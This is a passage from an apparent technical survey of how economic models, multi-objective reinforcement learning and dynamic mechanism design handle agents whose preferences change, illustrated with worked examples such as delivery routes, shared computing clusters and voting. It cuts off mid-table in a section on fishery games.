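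One of Rubinstein and Wolinsky's examples concerns houses that nobody may buy or sell. Suppose Ann values house A at 6 and house B at 2, while Ben values them at 4 and 2, so both want A. If everyone's valuation of B is then multiplied by 2.5, perhaps because its neighbourhood has become fashionable, Ann compares 6 with 5 and still chooses A, but Ben compares 4 with 5 and chooses B. Any factor between 2 and 3 would work. Rubinstein and Wolinsky prove that an equilibrium always exists in this housing model and that no other allocation would be better for someone and worse for nobody, judged by the original preferences.

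In another example, people give to a public fund or draw from it, and the weight on the pride of giving and the shame of taking adjusts until the fund balances. In a version for games, the players' actions must form a Nash equilibrium under the adjusted preferences and belong to a set of acceptable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, if only mutual cooperation is acceptable and each player's concern for the other, α, starts at 0.1, multiplying it by seven gives α = 0.7 and makes cooperation the best action for both.

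In the model of exchange at fixed prices, agreement of this kind can leave someone worse off than if they had kept their initial goods, judged by the preferences they began with. This cannot happen in an ordinary competitive market, because a person can always decline to trade. In the model, the person accepts the trade willingly because their preferences have shifted. Rubinstein, speaking for himself, writes that the model is a demonstration that something other than prices could bring order to an economy, not a recommendation or a description of real events.

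Rubinstein and Wolinsky come closer than the other economists to letting preferences respond to circumstances, since no rule fixes the weights in advance. But their model takes as given the original preferences, the set of feasible outcomes and the ways values can shift. It also describes the result of the adjustment without explaining how people get there. And the weights only multiply concerns that people already have, so if the two players in the prisoner's dilemma start with α = 0, no multiplier will make them care about each other.

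## Trained agents whose objectives are changed later, from 2005

Like Rubinstein and Wolinsky, some researchers in reinforcement learning treat a change of mind as a change in the weights on existing concerns. Their agents learn how their behaviour affects each concern separately, and an agent's owner can change the weights after training.

### Learning first and weighing later

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is not a single number but a vector r with one entry for each objective. A delivery firm might record profit as the first entry and clean air as the second. Each policy π then has a vector of values,

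V^π = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ],

and a utility function u turns this vector into a single number. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, u(V) = w · V, where the weights are not negative and add up to one.

Suppose the firm's program has learned a profitable policy worth (10, 2), a balanced one worth (7, 6) and a clean one worth (3, 9). The owner can compare them under any weights without further training.

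| Weight on profit | Profitable (10, 2) | Balanced (7, 6) | Clean (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | **8.4** | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | **6.5** | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | **7.8** |

The profitable policy is best when the weight on profit is above 4/7, the clean policy when it is below 3/7, and the balanced policy in between. If no other policy does better at any weighting, the program needs only these three, which form a convex coverage set. Natarajan and Tadepalli pointed out in 2005 that a finite number of policies can cover infinitely many preferences in this way.

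The weights are an example of the reward parameter θ, but this method does not need a law of motion for them, so the programmers do not have to predict how often the owner will change their mind. However, the program picks the policy that would be best if the weights never changed again. A firm that expects its owner to care more about fumes next year might lease its diesel vans instead of buying them, but this kind of training does not favour leasing.

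*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes two situations that call for such a set of policies. In one, the "dynamic utility function" scenario, a person's preferences change over time while the environment and the reward vector stay the same. A program with a coverage set can switch policies at once, while a program with only one policy would behave badly until it had adapted that policy to the change.

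In the "review and adjust" scenario, people are also unsure what they want. They choose a policy from the set, review it before the program carries it out, and choose again if their preferences have changed. The review may also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control program that treats pollution as a single objective until somebody sees high levels around a school on a map. The designers then have to split the objective in two, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places.

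Switching policies quickly does not always change the results quickly. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A new government can pick a different plan from the set immediately, but it still has to pay for cancelled orders and retraining.

Weighted sums also cannot represent some reasonable preferences. If the balanced policy were worth (6, 5) instead of (7, 6), neither of the others would beat it on both objectives, yet no weights would select it. At equal weights, for example, it would be worth 5.5 and the others 6. An owner who cares only about whichever objective does worse would still choose it, because its lower value is 5, while the others' are 2 and 3.

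Even this choice depends on the period over which the owner judges the results. A program that alternates daily between the profitable and the clean policy averages (6.5, 5.5), which beats (6, 5) on both objectives. Alternating is therefore better for an owner who looks at yearly averages, but not for one who wants every day to be acceptable, because each day the worse objective would be worth only 2 or 3.

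### One network for all weights

The number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) report that most work considers only two to four objectives, whereas a system based on Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values would need ten.

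Instead of storing separate policies, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one neural network that takes the weights as an input. Its output Q(s, a, w) is a vector, which estimates how much of each objective the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for weights w. Each training step moves this estimate towards

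r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*),

where a\* and w\* are the next action and the weights that make w · Q(s′, a\*, w\*) as large as possible. The weights w always judge the result, but the search over w\* lets the network reuse what it has learned for other weights. A clean route that it discovered when profit had a weight of 0.2 may turn out to be the best route at 0.5 as well.

In one test, the agent walked through a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, which contained different amounts of six nutrients. Every fruit was the best choice for some weighting of the nutrients. On average, the network's utility was 0.6% below the best possible, compared with 1.6% for a similar network that searched only over actions. Both networks did worse when the tree had 128 fruits.

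The agent can also estimate unknown weights from rewards on the new task, but someone has to supply rewards that already reflect the new interest. After 15 attempts, it put at least 0.75 of the weight on the right nutrient in each of six fruit-tree tasks. It was less reliable in the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where it put the largest weight on a wrong objective in two of five variants after 100 attempts.

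Vamplew and colleagues describe a method by Ramé and colleagues that takes less computation for very large models. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model for each objective. They then produced a model for a particular trade-off by averaging the copies' parameters, weighting each copy by the desired importance of its objective.

### Successor features

Successor features offer a way to combine policies that a program has already learned. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features φ, such as profit and clean air:

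r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w.

The successor features of a policy π are the total discounted features that it will collect after taking action a in state s:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

The value of the action under any weights is then

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

When the weights change, the program recalculates this product for each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If its estimates are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy and can be better.

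For example, suppose that a delivery day has a morning and an afternoon round, and ignore discounting.

| | Profitable option | Clean option |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | (5, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Afternoon | (5, 1) | (1, 4) |

The program has stored only the profitable policy, worth (10, 2) over the day, and the clean policy, worth (3, 9). At equal weights, each is worth 6. In the morning, the program calculates that taking the clean option and then following the profitable policy would yield (7, 6), worth 6.5, so it takes the clean option. In the afternoon, the profitable option is worth 3 and the clean one 2.5, so it takes the profitable option and ends up following the balanced policy, although it never trained for equal weights.

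### When other agents respond

With a single agent, the value vector of a stored policy remains correct when the owner's preferences change, because the weights affect only how the owner judges the results. In a game, the vector also depends on the other players' behaviour, which may change because their own weights have changed or in response to the agent's new policy.

Two warehouse robots might have learned a fast routine for sharing a corridor, worth (10, 2) in speed and energy saving, and a frugal one, worth (3, 9). If each follows a different routine, they block each other and get (1, 1). Their owner now lowers the weight on speed from 0.8 to 0.2, which makes the fast routine worth 3.6 and the frugal one 7.8. A robot that switches alone makes things worse, because a mismatch is worth only 1. Both routines are equilibria under the new weights, so the robots need to switch at the same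 time.

Hayes and colleagues note that an altruistic agent can treat other agents' utilities as objectives. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program could record the two players' payoffs separately and weight the other player's payoff by α. Two programs that had learned policies for every α could start to cooperate as soon as their owners became friends and entered α = 0.8. But at α = 0.5, they would still have to settle which one cooperates.

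Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, study agents that do not know each other's weights. They look for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does its best given its own information and its beliefs about the others. According to one of their theorems, this concept does not apply when agents know only that the others' weights are drawn uniformly at random. This is hard to reconcile with the usual theory of Bayesian games, where players often know only the probability distribution of each other's private information, and an equilibrium still exists under fairly mild conditions.

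Their experiments support the narrower claim that agents learn better if training shows them how weights affect behaviour. During training, a shared network receives every agent's observations, actions and weights, and learns how much each agent matters to each of the others. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations and weights, without communicating. The method achieved the highest average utility in all nine test environments. In one that involved catching a target, it scored 528, compared with 161 for agents that learned from their own weights alone and 256 for agents that could see everyone's weights.

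In these experiments, each agent's weights change with what it observes, according to a fixed rule. For example, a traveller who is short of time cares more about punctuality than price. The agents learn the effects of this rule during training. If a traveller with plenty of time also came to care more about punctuality, the rule would have changed, and the other agents' learned expectations would be wrong.

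### A mobile network with changing priorities

In *Towards Adaptive IMFs*, Dey, Perepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents could follow changed priorities in a mobile network. The work came mainly from the telecommunications company Ericsson. In their emulated network, three services compete for capacity: video calls, a low-latency service for uses such as factory control, and many small connected devices. The operator wants a video quality score of at least 3, and packet loss of at most 2% for the low-latency service and 4% for the devices.

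Three learning agents adjust how the network prioritises each service's data packets, and another three adjust the services' maximum bit rates. A supervisor, also trained by reinforcement learning, gives these agents sub-goals. The operator's overall utility is

Z(x) = P₁ f₁(T₁ − x₁) + P₂ f₂(T₂ − x₂) + … + Pₙ fₙ(Tₙ − xₙ),

where xᵢ is the current measurement for service i, Tᵢ is its target and Pᵢ is its priority. The function fᵢ determines how much a miss matters. If d is the distance from the target, the linear form is −d, the logarithmic form is −ln d and the quadratic form is −d².

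| Improvement | Linear gain | Logarithmic gain | Quadratic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss falls from 7 to 5 | 2 | 0.34 | 24 |
| Miss falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.61 | 0.24 |

Dey and colleagues use the example in the first row to argue that the quadratic form is strict and the logarithmic form tolerant. In the second row, which is close to the target, the logarithmic form is stricter. An operator who chose the quadratic form for its strictness could therefore get more tolerance for small misses.

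They trained the supervisor only on the linear form, with every priority set to 1. During execution, it receives no reward signal, so it can't discover new priorities by trial and error. Instead, the operator specifies the priorities and the utility functions, and the system calculates an input for each service:

yᵢ = Pᵢ f(|xᵢ − Tᵢ|) / f(range of x).

A small additional network summarizes these inputs, and the supervisor uses the summary to set sub-goals. The baseline was the group's earlier supervisor, which had the same kind of training but lacked these inputs.

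With 20 megabits per second (Mbps), the network had just enough capacity for all three services. Dey and colleagues then gave the low-latency service a quadratic utility and raised the devices' priority to 5. The new supervisor met all three targets without retraining, and the low-latency service reached its target first. The baseline performed worse than before the change.

At 10 Mbps, the network could not meet every target, so priorities mattered more. In each test, Dey and colleagues raised one service's priority in steps from 1 to 10 and left the others at 1. They measured each service's error as its average distance from the target over 20 time steps, divided by the target.

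| Utility after training | New supervisor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic for all | The favoured service's error fell while the others' rose | Errors fluctuated without favouring the chosen service |
| Quadratic for all | The same pattern, but stronger | Failed to favour the chosen service |
| Linear for video, quadratic for low latency, logarithmic for devices | Followed the priorities, most strongly for low latency | Failed to favour the chosen service |
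| Linear for all | Followed the priorities | Better than in the other tests, but worse than the new supervisor |

Dey and colleagues present the errors as graphs and give few exact figures. They report that, at a video priority of 8, the quadratic form improved the video error by "more than 100%" over the logarithmic form, which presumably means the logarithmic form's error was more than twice as large.

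The results suggest that a supervisor can respond to a utility function it was not trained on, but the reason is less clear. Missing a target by half the possible range gives the supervisor an input of 0.5 under the linear function and 0.25 under the quadratic one. If the supervisor treated larger inputs as more urgent, it would prioritize the service with the quadratic function less, yet that service improved fastest.

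In a final test, Dey and colleagues added targets for latency and power consumption, for a total of six. The new supervisor again handled changed priorities and utility functions, and power consumption improved by about 20%. But they had trained it on all six targets beforehand, and did not test whether an operator could add a latency target to a supervisor trained only on video quality and packet loss.

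### Objectives that come and go

In some tasks, the number of objectives changes. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (April 2026), Shabadi and Mallik consider a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each hungry cat is a separate objective, which disappears when the cat is fed or wanders off. Every objective has its own policy, and the policies bid for control of the robot at regular intervals. The highest bidder chooses the robot's actions until the next auction. When a new cat appears, the system adds another copy of the same policy.

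To discourage exaggerated bids, the designers subtract a penalty of ρ times the bid from a policy's reward. In the "Winner-Pays" version, only the winner is penalised. Suppose one policy would gain 5 from winning, another would gain 3, and ρ = 0.5. A bid of 7 then carries a penalty of 3.5, which is more than the second policy would gain but leaves the first with a net gain of 1.5. Shabadi and Mallik prove that in any equilibrium without randomising, the policy with the most to gain wins, provided that its gain exceeds the next highest by more than ρ and the maximum bid is high enough. In the "All-Pay" version, every bidder is penalised and the policies randomise their bids. With at least three policies, the one with the most to gain wins with probability 1 − 3/(2 × 5) = 0.7 in this example.

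These policies belong to one robot, so its designers can impose the penalty. Agents with different owners may still have reasons to misreport their interests under any such penalty.

The researchers trained the system with eight cats and counted the requests it met minus those that expired.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 |
| Single policy, with rewards weighted by urgency | 51.8 |
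| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 |
| Deep W-learning, an earlier method with one policy per objective | −10.3 |
| Single policy, with a plain sum of rewards | −51.6 |

The All-Pay auction did best, but much of its advantage over a single policy disappeared once that policy's rewards accounted for urgency. In the video game *Assault*, both auctions scored well above a single policy, even though bids in the Winner-Pays version were usually zero. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that the gain there may come from splitting the task into separate objectives rather than from the bidding.

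The system also worked with up to 14 cats without retraining, although more requests can expire as the number grows. New objectives must belong to the same family as the old ones, such as reaching a target. In another experiment, the robot also had to recharge its battery. The researchers gave this task a separate policy and a rule that increased its bids according to the battery level.

Hayes and colleagues object in general to treating the objectives of one agent as competing players, because an equilibrium between objectives may not reflect what the user wants. In the cat feeder, for example, the auction may send the robot to one urgent cat alone in a corner, even when feeding a group of less urgent cats in the opposite corner would achieve more.

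### What counts as adapting

In their review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025, since revised), Hu, Hady and colleagues argue that an experiment should specify what changes, when it changes, how the agents may adapt and what counts as success. They distinguish four levels of adaptation, in which an agent reuses its policy unchanged, receives new information without further training, continues learning in the new setting, or trains again from the beginning. The Ericsson supervisor is at the second level because it receives new priorities without further training.

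The training method can also become unsuitable when interests change. According to Hu and colleagues, value-decomposition methods, which divide a team's value among its members, suit tasks with a shared reward but not competitive ones. If the owners of two cooperating programs became rivals, the programs would need a different kind of training, not just new weights.

Weights can differ within a team even when everyone serves the same interests. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, give a team fixed weights on completing a task and saving energy. Each agent also learns weights of its own, which guide its training. For agent i, the method compares the joint action a with the average result if only agent i had acted differently:

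Aᵢ = Q(o, a) − E[Q(o, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))].

Here o stands for all the agents' observations, and Aᵢ has one entry for each objective. The agent's own weights combine these entries into a single learning signal. After each policy update, the method measures the team's performance under the team's weights, then adjusts the agents' weights in the direction that would have improved it. In the more flexible version, an agent's weights also depend on its current situation, so one agent can concentrate on the task while another saves energy.

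Xia and Herrmann tested the method on four cooperative tasks. They measured the range and quality of the trade-offs it found using hypervolume, the area of possible results that the learned policies match or beat. The system scored 0.4% to 1.6% higher with individual weights than without them. In three of the four tasks, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of at least one version, so the benefit is uncertain.

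The agents' individual weights serve the team's interests but don't indicate when those interests have changed. Xia and Herrmann trained a separate policy for each setting of the team's weights, so a user who changes their mind has to pick another stored policy. They also tested MO-MIX, which uses a single network for all team weights, and it scored considerably lower. They suggest that one network may have difficulty representing every trade-off with the same amount of training, although MO-MIX also had to use a coarser set of actions.

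Standard benchmarks such as MOMAland provide vector rewards for several agents, but a vector reward alone does not test how agents handle a change of interests. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) models an AI manager that assigns work to people and other AI agents. The model's state includes the client's weights on cost, speed and quality, which can change during the project and may be only partly visible to the manager. In tests on 20 simulated workflows, managers based on the language model GPT-5 struggled to complete the goals, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once. These measures assess the work as a whole, not how quickly a manager notices that the client's priorities have changed.

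### Interests that no weight can express

Like state augmentation, all these methods require the designers to represent the relevant concerns before the change. For systems that serve many people, Vamplew and colleagues explicitly require the objectives to include everything that any of those people considers relevant. This is hard even for one person, since people often discover what matters to them only when they see the results.

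For example, two of the delivery program's routes may both be worth (7, 6) in profit and clean air, though only one passes a school. Every utility function of profit and clean air gives these routes the same value.

If the firm has kept records of where its vans went, it can add a third objective and work out how each stored policy would have scored on it. It would then prefer a policy worth (7, 6, 8) to one worth (7, 6, 1). This takes less computation than training again, but the program can choose only among policies it learned without regard to schools, and all of them may be bad for the children. Successor features can help by combining parts of these policies, but only if the program has estimated the third feature for individual actions as well as for whole days.

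## Getting agents to report changed interests, from 2010

In the Ericsson experiments, a single operator set the priorities of all three services. If each service had belonged to a different company, every company would have had a reason to claim the highest priority. The same problem arises whenever several parties share something and each alone knows what it currently wants, because a rule that responds to reports of changed interests gives them a reason to make false reports.

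Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how rules can lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. Suppose two research groups share a computing cluster that only one can use each month. Group 1 has a deadline, so the cluster is worth 10 to it in the first month and 4 in the second. Group 2 values it at 6 in both months. The efficient allocation, which has the highest total value, gives the cluster to group 1 first and then to group 2. But if the manager gave it to whichever group reported the higher value, group 1 could keep it in the second month by concealing that its deadline had passed.

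### Paying for the loss to others

By the 1970s, economists had a remedy for one-shot decisions. In the pivot mechanism, each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Without group 1, group 2 would have had the cluster in the first month, so group 1 pays 6. In the second month, group 2 causes group 1 a loss of 4, so group 2 pays 4.

| Month | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | User | Payment | User's net gain |
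|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | Group 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | Group 2 | 4 | 2 |

A group gains nothing by lying, because its report affects whether it gets the cluster but not the price it pays. If group 1 conceals its change in the second month and still reports 10, it pays 6 for a cluster worth only 4 to it. If it reports 7 instead of 10 in the first month, it still pays 6, and if it reports 5, it loses the cluster and the net gain of 4. Group 2 could win the first month by reporting 11, but it would then pay 10 for a cluster worth only 6 to it.

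A separate calculation each month is enough here because using the cluster in one month doesn't affect its value in the next. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extended the method to cases where it does. Each agent has a type θᵢ, which corresponds to the reward parameter in earlier sections. The type changes from period to period by a random process that may depend on the decision taken. Everyone knows the process, but only the agent itself sees its current type.

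In each period, the agents report their types, and the mechanism chooses the decision a that maximises the expected total value, present and future. It also works out a₋ᵢ, the decision that would have been best for everyone except agent i. Agent i then pays

pᵢ = Σⱼ [vⱼ(a₋ᵢ) − vⱼ(a)] + γ [W₋ᵢ(after a₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(after a)].

The sum runs over the other agents, vⱼ is agent j's value in this period, γ is the discount factor, and W₋ᵢ is the total the others could expect from the next period onwards if agent i were absent. The first part of the payment is the loss agent i causes the others now, and the second is the loss today's decision causes them later.

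Suppose group 1's value falls to 4 only if it used the cluster in the first month. Otherwise, its work piles up and the value rises to 12. Ignoring discounting, the possible schedules are worth the following.

| User in first month | User in second month | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

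Group 2 should now go first. Group 1 then loses a value of 10 in the first month, but its value in the second month rises from 4 to 12, a gain of 8. Group 2 therefore pays 10 − 8 = 2, group 1's net loss. Group 1 pays 6 in the second month because its use that month deprives group 2 of a value of 6.

If the payment ignored the future, group 2 would have to pay 10 for a month worth 6 to it. It would do better to report a value below 2, which would put group 1 first and reduce the total from 18 to 16. With the correct payment, group 2 gains 4 by telling the truth, but would gain only 2 if it gave up the first month and won the second at a price of 4. Group 1 needs no extra charge for how its use affects its own later value, because it bears those effects itself.

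In both versions of the example, each group's net gain is its marginal contribution, the amount by which its presence raises the total. In the second version, the total would be 14 without group 2 and 12 without group 1, so group 2 gains 4 and group 1 gains 6. The proof that honesty is best uses this fact. Agent i receives the total value minus what the others could have had without it, and its reports cannot change what the others could have had. It therefore does best when the total is as large as possible, and the mechanism can maximise the total only if it has the agent's true type.

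The payments can be much smaller than in a one-shot auction. Bergemann and Välimäki discuss a scheduling problem in which each agent has a single task to complete. If the two groups each needed the cluster only once, with values of 10 and 6 and γ = 0.9, group 1 would only delay group 2 by a month, so it would pay 6 − 5.4 = 0.6.

Cavallo, Parkes and Singh had proposed similar payments in 2006, but their version guaranteed only that agents would want to join. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, agents also want to stay after every possible history, because an agent's marginal contribution is never negative. Reporting honestly is best for each agent whatever the others' current types are, provided that the others are honest too. In the one-shot mechanism, honesty is best even if the others lie, but this stronger guarantee does not hold over several periods, because the payments depend on forecasts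 of what the others will later want and report.

### Keeping the money among the agents

In the first version of the example, the manager collects 10 over the two months. The groups would like this money back, but a refund that depended on their reports could give them a new reason to lie. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) found a way for the agents to pay only each other, so no money is left over.

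Suppose group 1's value in the second month is equally likely to stay at 10 or fall to 4, while group 2's is known to be 6. Before group 1 reports, group 2 has an even chance of getting the cluster, so its expected value is 3. If group 1 reports 10, group 2's expected value falls to 0, so group 1 pays group 2 the difference of 3. If group 1 reports 4, group 2's expected value rises to 6, so group 2 pays group 1 3.

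| Group 1's true value | Net gain if it reports 10 | Net gain if it reports 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 |

Group 1 is effectively paid for announcing that it needs the cluster less. In the general mechanism, each agent's incentive payment depends only on how its latest report differs from what everyone expected based on earlier reports. If that agent is honest, these differences average out to zero, so the others cannot profit from their side of the payment by distorting their own reports.

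This method requires that one agent's private information does not directly affect the distribution of another's. Honesty is best only on average over the others' types, and an agent may prefer to leave when it owes money. Athey and Segal show that the arrangement can work without outside enforcement if the agents are patient enough and their types keep changing among a finite number of possibilities, with their starting types having no lasting influence.

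Both mechanisms have an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, but they may also have others. In the first version of the cluster example, group 2 could report 0 in the first month and group 1 could report 0 in the second. The allocation would stay the same, and nobody would pay anything. More seriously, *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* proves that both mechanisms may be left with only inefficient equilibria if agents rule out any strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. The paper proposes an alternative in which each agent can guarantee itself a specific expected payoff by being truthful. Since these guarantees add up to the largest possible total, no group of agents can gain by colluding.

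### What the designer has to know and promise

The dynamic pivot mechanism requires little commitment from a designer who wants efficiency. The efficient plan remains efficient in later periods, so the designer only has to honour the current period's payments. But a designer who wants revenue needs to make credible promises about the future. If group 1 reported a value of 10 in January, a profit-seeking owner might charge it 9.9 in February. Group 1 would expect this and report a lower value in January.

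These mechanisms use money to compare agents' interests as well as to discourage lies. Utilities have no common scale, so the mechanisms use willingness to pay instead, assuming that a unit of money is always worth the same to everyone. But a change of interests can also change how much someone cares about money. A group that has just received a large grant may offer twice as much for the cluster without needing it any more than before, and the mechanism will treat its need as having doubled.

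The designer also has to know how interests change. If the manager wrongly believed that group 1's value would fall to 4 whether or not it used the cluster, the manager would put group 1 first and reduce the total by 2. In their survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2017), Bergemann and Välimäki acknowledge that the efficient choice depends on these details and that assuming everyone shares the same expectations is a strong assumption. They suggest that disagreement about the future may be one reason search engines sell most advertising in separate auctions rather than through long-term contracts. In 2017, Mirrokni and colleagues designed a mechanism that guarantees a minimum revenue even if the buyer and seller disagree about what will happen.

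As with state augmentation, the designer also needs a list of possible interests. For example, each group can tell the cluster manager only what each month is worth to it, so group 1 could not report that it objects to what group 2 computes.

### When the mechanism changes what people want

Bergemann and Välimäki's model allows decisions to change later types, as long as the designer knows how they do so. This makes the meaning of "efficient" less obvious. Suppose the cluster is worth only 3 to group 1 in the first month. In the second, it will be worth 20 if the group has become used to it and 4 otherwise. Group 2 values it at 6 each month. The efficient plan gives group 1 the cluster in both months, for a total value of 23. That total includes the full 20, even though the first month's allocation created the need. Researchers who study systems that shape preferences ask whether value created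 this way should count in full.

Pavan wrote another survey, *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, for a 2015 congress, and named robustness and "endogenous types" as areas he expected to attract attention. Types, meaning agents' private information, are endogenous when the mechanism's decisions affect them, as in habit formation, addiction and learning by doing. Most earlier work had assumed that types change independently of these decisions.

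Pavan used "robustness" to mean that results do not depend on technical assumptions about how types change. He and his colleagues start with a seller's most profitable contract and consider small alterations that would keep buyers honest. No such alteration can raise profit, so they can work out some of the contract's properties without solving for the whole contract. For example, sellers often provide too little to some buyers so that others will not understate their values. This distortion eventually disappears on average if a buyer's current type is almost no help in predicting their type in the distant future, provided that the seller can still adjust the quantity in either direction.

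Pavan's main example of endogenous types comes from his work with Miltos Makris on income tax. People who work more when young become more productive later (learning by doing), but the government cannot observe productivity directly. It therefore has to leave highly productive people some extra income, or they would pass themselves off as less productive. In a simple two-period version, the optimal marginal tax rate is the same in both periods without learning by doing, but higher in the first period with it. The government discourages some early work because that work would create more of the highly productive people who must be left extra income.

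This result suggests a risk for any system that asks people what they want. If some interests are easier to elicit than others, a designer who can influence people's interests has a reason to encourage the easier ones, even if they wouldn't otherwise make people better off. Pavan wrote that "a lot of work remains to be done", including on designers who can make only limited promises to agents whose information keeps changing.

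### Voting without money

Many groups cannot or do not want to use payments. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) considered MoveOn, an American advocacy organisation with more than five million members. Each time MoveOn chose a cause to campaign for, its members' preferences might change, and the next choice had to account for this.

In their model, a state is every member's current ranking of the alternatives, and an action is the choice of a winner. Each member's next ranking depends on the present one and on the winner, according to known probabilities. A policy assigns a winner to every possible set of rankings, so it is also a voting rule. The designer adds a reward, such as one point whenever the organisation picks a cause that a majority prefers to each of the others.

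The policy with the highest long-run reward may be a bad voting rule. For example, it could choose a cause because campaigning for it would unite the members later, even if every member ranks it below another cause. Parkes and Procaccia therefore looked for the best policy that also meets standard requirements, such as never choosing an alternative if there is another that everyone prefers.

Three causes can be ranked in six ways, so ten members have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sets of rankings, each of which is a separate state. But if all ten change their minds according to the same probabilities, only the number of members with each ranking matters, which leaves 3,003 states. Parkes and Procaccia use this kind of grouping to find optimal policies in time that grows only polynomially with the number of members, as long as there are few causes and few kinds of member.

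They did not try to make members report truthfully, and called the question "moot" in their setting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had proved in the 1970s that when there are at least three possible winners, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a false ranking. False rankings can distort the current decision, and when preferences evolve, they also give the designer a wrong starting point for predicting what members will want next.

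Parkes and Procaccia mention an approach by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that can replace money when people face many separate decisions. It requires each person's reports to match the known frequencies of their preferences. For example, a research group that urgently needs the cluster three days in ten may report an urgent need on only three days in ten, so it does best to save those reports for the days when its need is urgent. However, the method assumes that the frequencies stay the same and that one decision does not affect preferences in the next. If the group's urgent needs become more frequent, it will run out of urgent reports, just as a group that exaggerated would.

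### Mechanisms that learn

Since 2022, computer scientists have worked on mechanisms that work without a law of motion known in advance. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022), a seller uses reinforcement learning to learn how its decisions change a shared state, while the buyers report their reward functions. Only the seller acts in this environment, so it is not a Markov game between the buyers.

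Learning the payments is harder than learning the best decisions. To charge each of ten buyers for the loss it causes, the seller needs eleven plans, one for all ten buyers and one for each group of nine. It never carries out the plans for groups of nine, so it may have little experience of the states they would lead to. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a method that begins with "reward-free" exploration, in which the seller tries to learn how the whole environment works without favouring any particular objective. It can then use the same data for all eleven plans.

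*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) extends this work to auctions that continue indefinitely. The bidders' values may vary with the state, but each bidder has one reward function that covers all states. These methods do not need a known law of motion, but they still assume fixed rewards. If a bidder came to value the same state differently for a reason not recorded in the state, the seller would draw wrong conclusions from its past data.

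A mechanism that learns from reports gives agents a new reason to lie, because a false report can influence later prices. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a principal who wants truthful reports from several agents but initially knows nothing about their beliefs. The mechanism estimates those beliefs and sets payments that would keep agents honest under every belief still consistent with the data. As the range of plausible beliefs narrows, it can lower the payments. With high probability, the agents remain truthful throughout, and total regret grows roughly as N√T for N agents and T rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds cuts the average regret per round by about half. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive mechanism can do better in the long run. The guarantee depends on old reports remaining informative, and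 a sudden change in the agents could make the range of plausible beliefs too narrow.

Software agents may also act on their own after reporting. An agent could request the cluster for an urgent job and then use it for something else. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (October 2026) gives an exact test for when such an agent will report truthfully and act as instructed. First, after an honest report, following the instruction must be the agent's best action. Second, the agent must not gain by lying once, taking whatever action is then best for it, and being honest and obedient from the next period on. The designer has to check the lie and the action together, because a lie that wouldn't help an obedient agent may help one that also ignores its instructions.

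## Learning while the payoffs change, from 2016

Participants in a mechanism can report that their interests have changed, but in most games nobody collects such reports. Each player sees only the payoffs it receives and adjusts its behaviour when they change. How well this works depends mainly on how much the payoffs change, and sometimes the players themselves cause the changes.

### When play itself changes the payoffs

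In a fishery, the reward for fishing intensively depends on the size of the fish stock, which depends on how many boats fish intensively. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020) gives this as an example of a two-way influence that most game-theoretic analyses leave out, because they treat the interaction as fixed or let it vary only with outside conditions.

*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) modelled this influence with two versions of one game. When the shared resource is full, players face a prisoner's dilemma. When it is exhausted, the payoffs of the two actions swap, so cooperation becomes dominant.

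| Player's own action | Full, other cooperates | Full, other defects | Exhausted, other cooperates | Exhausted, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
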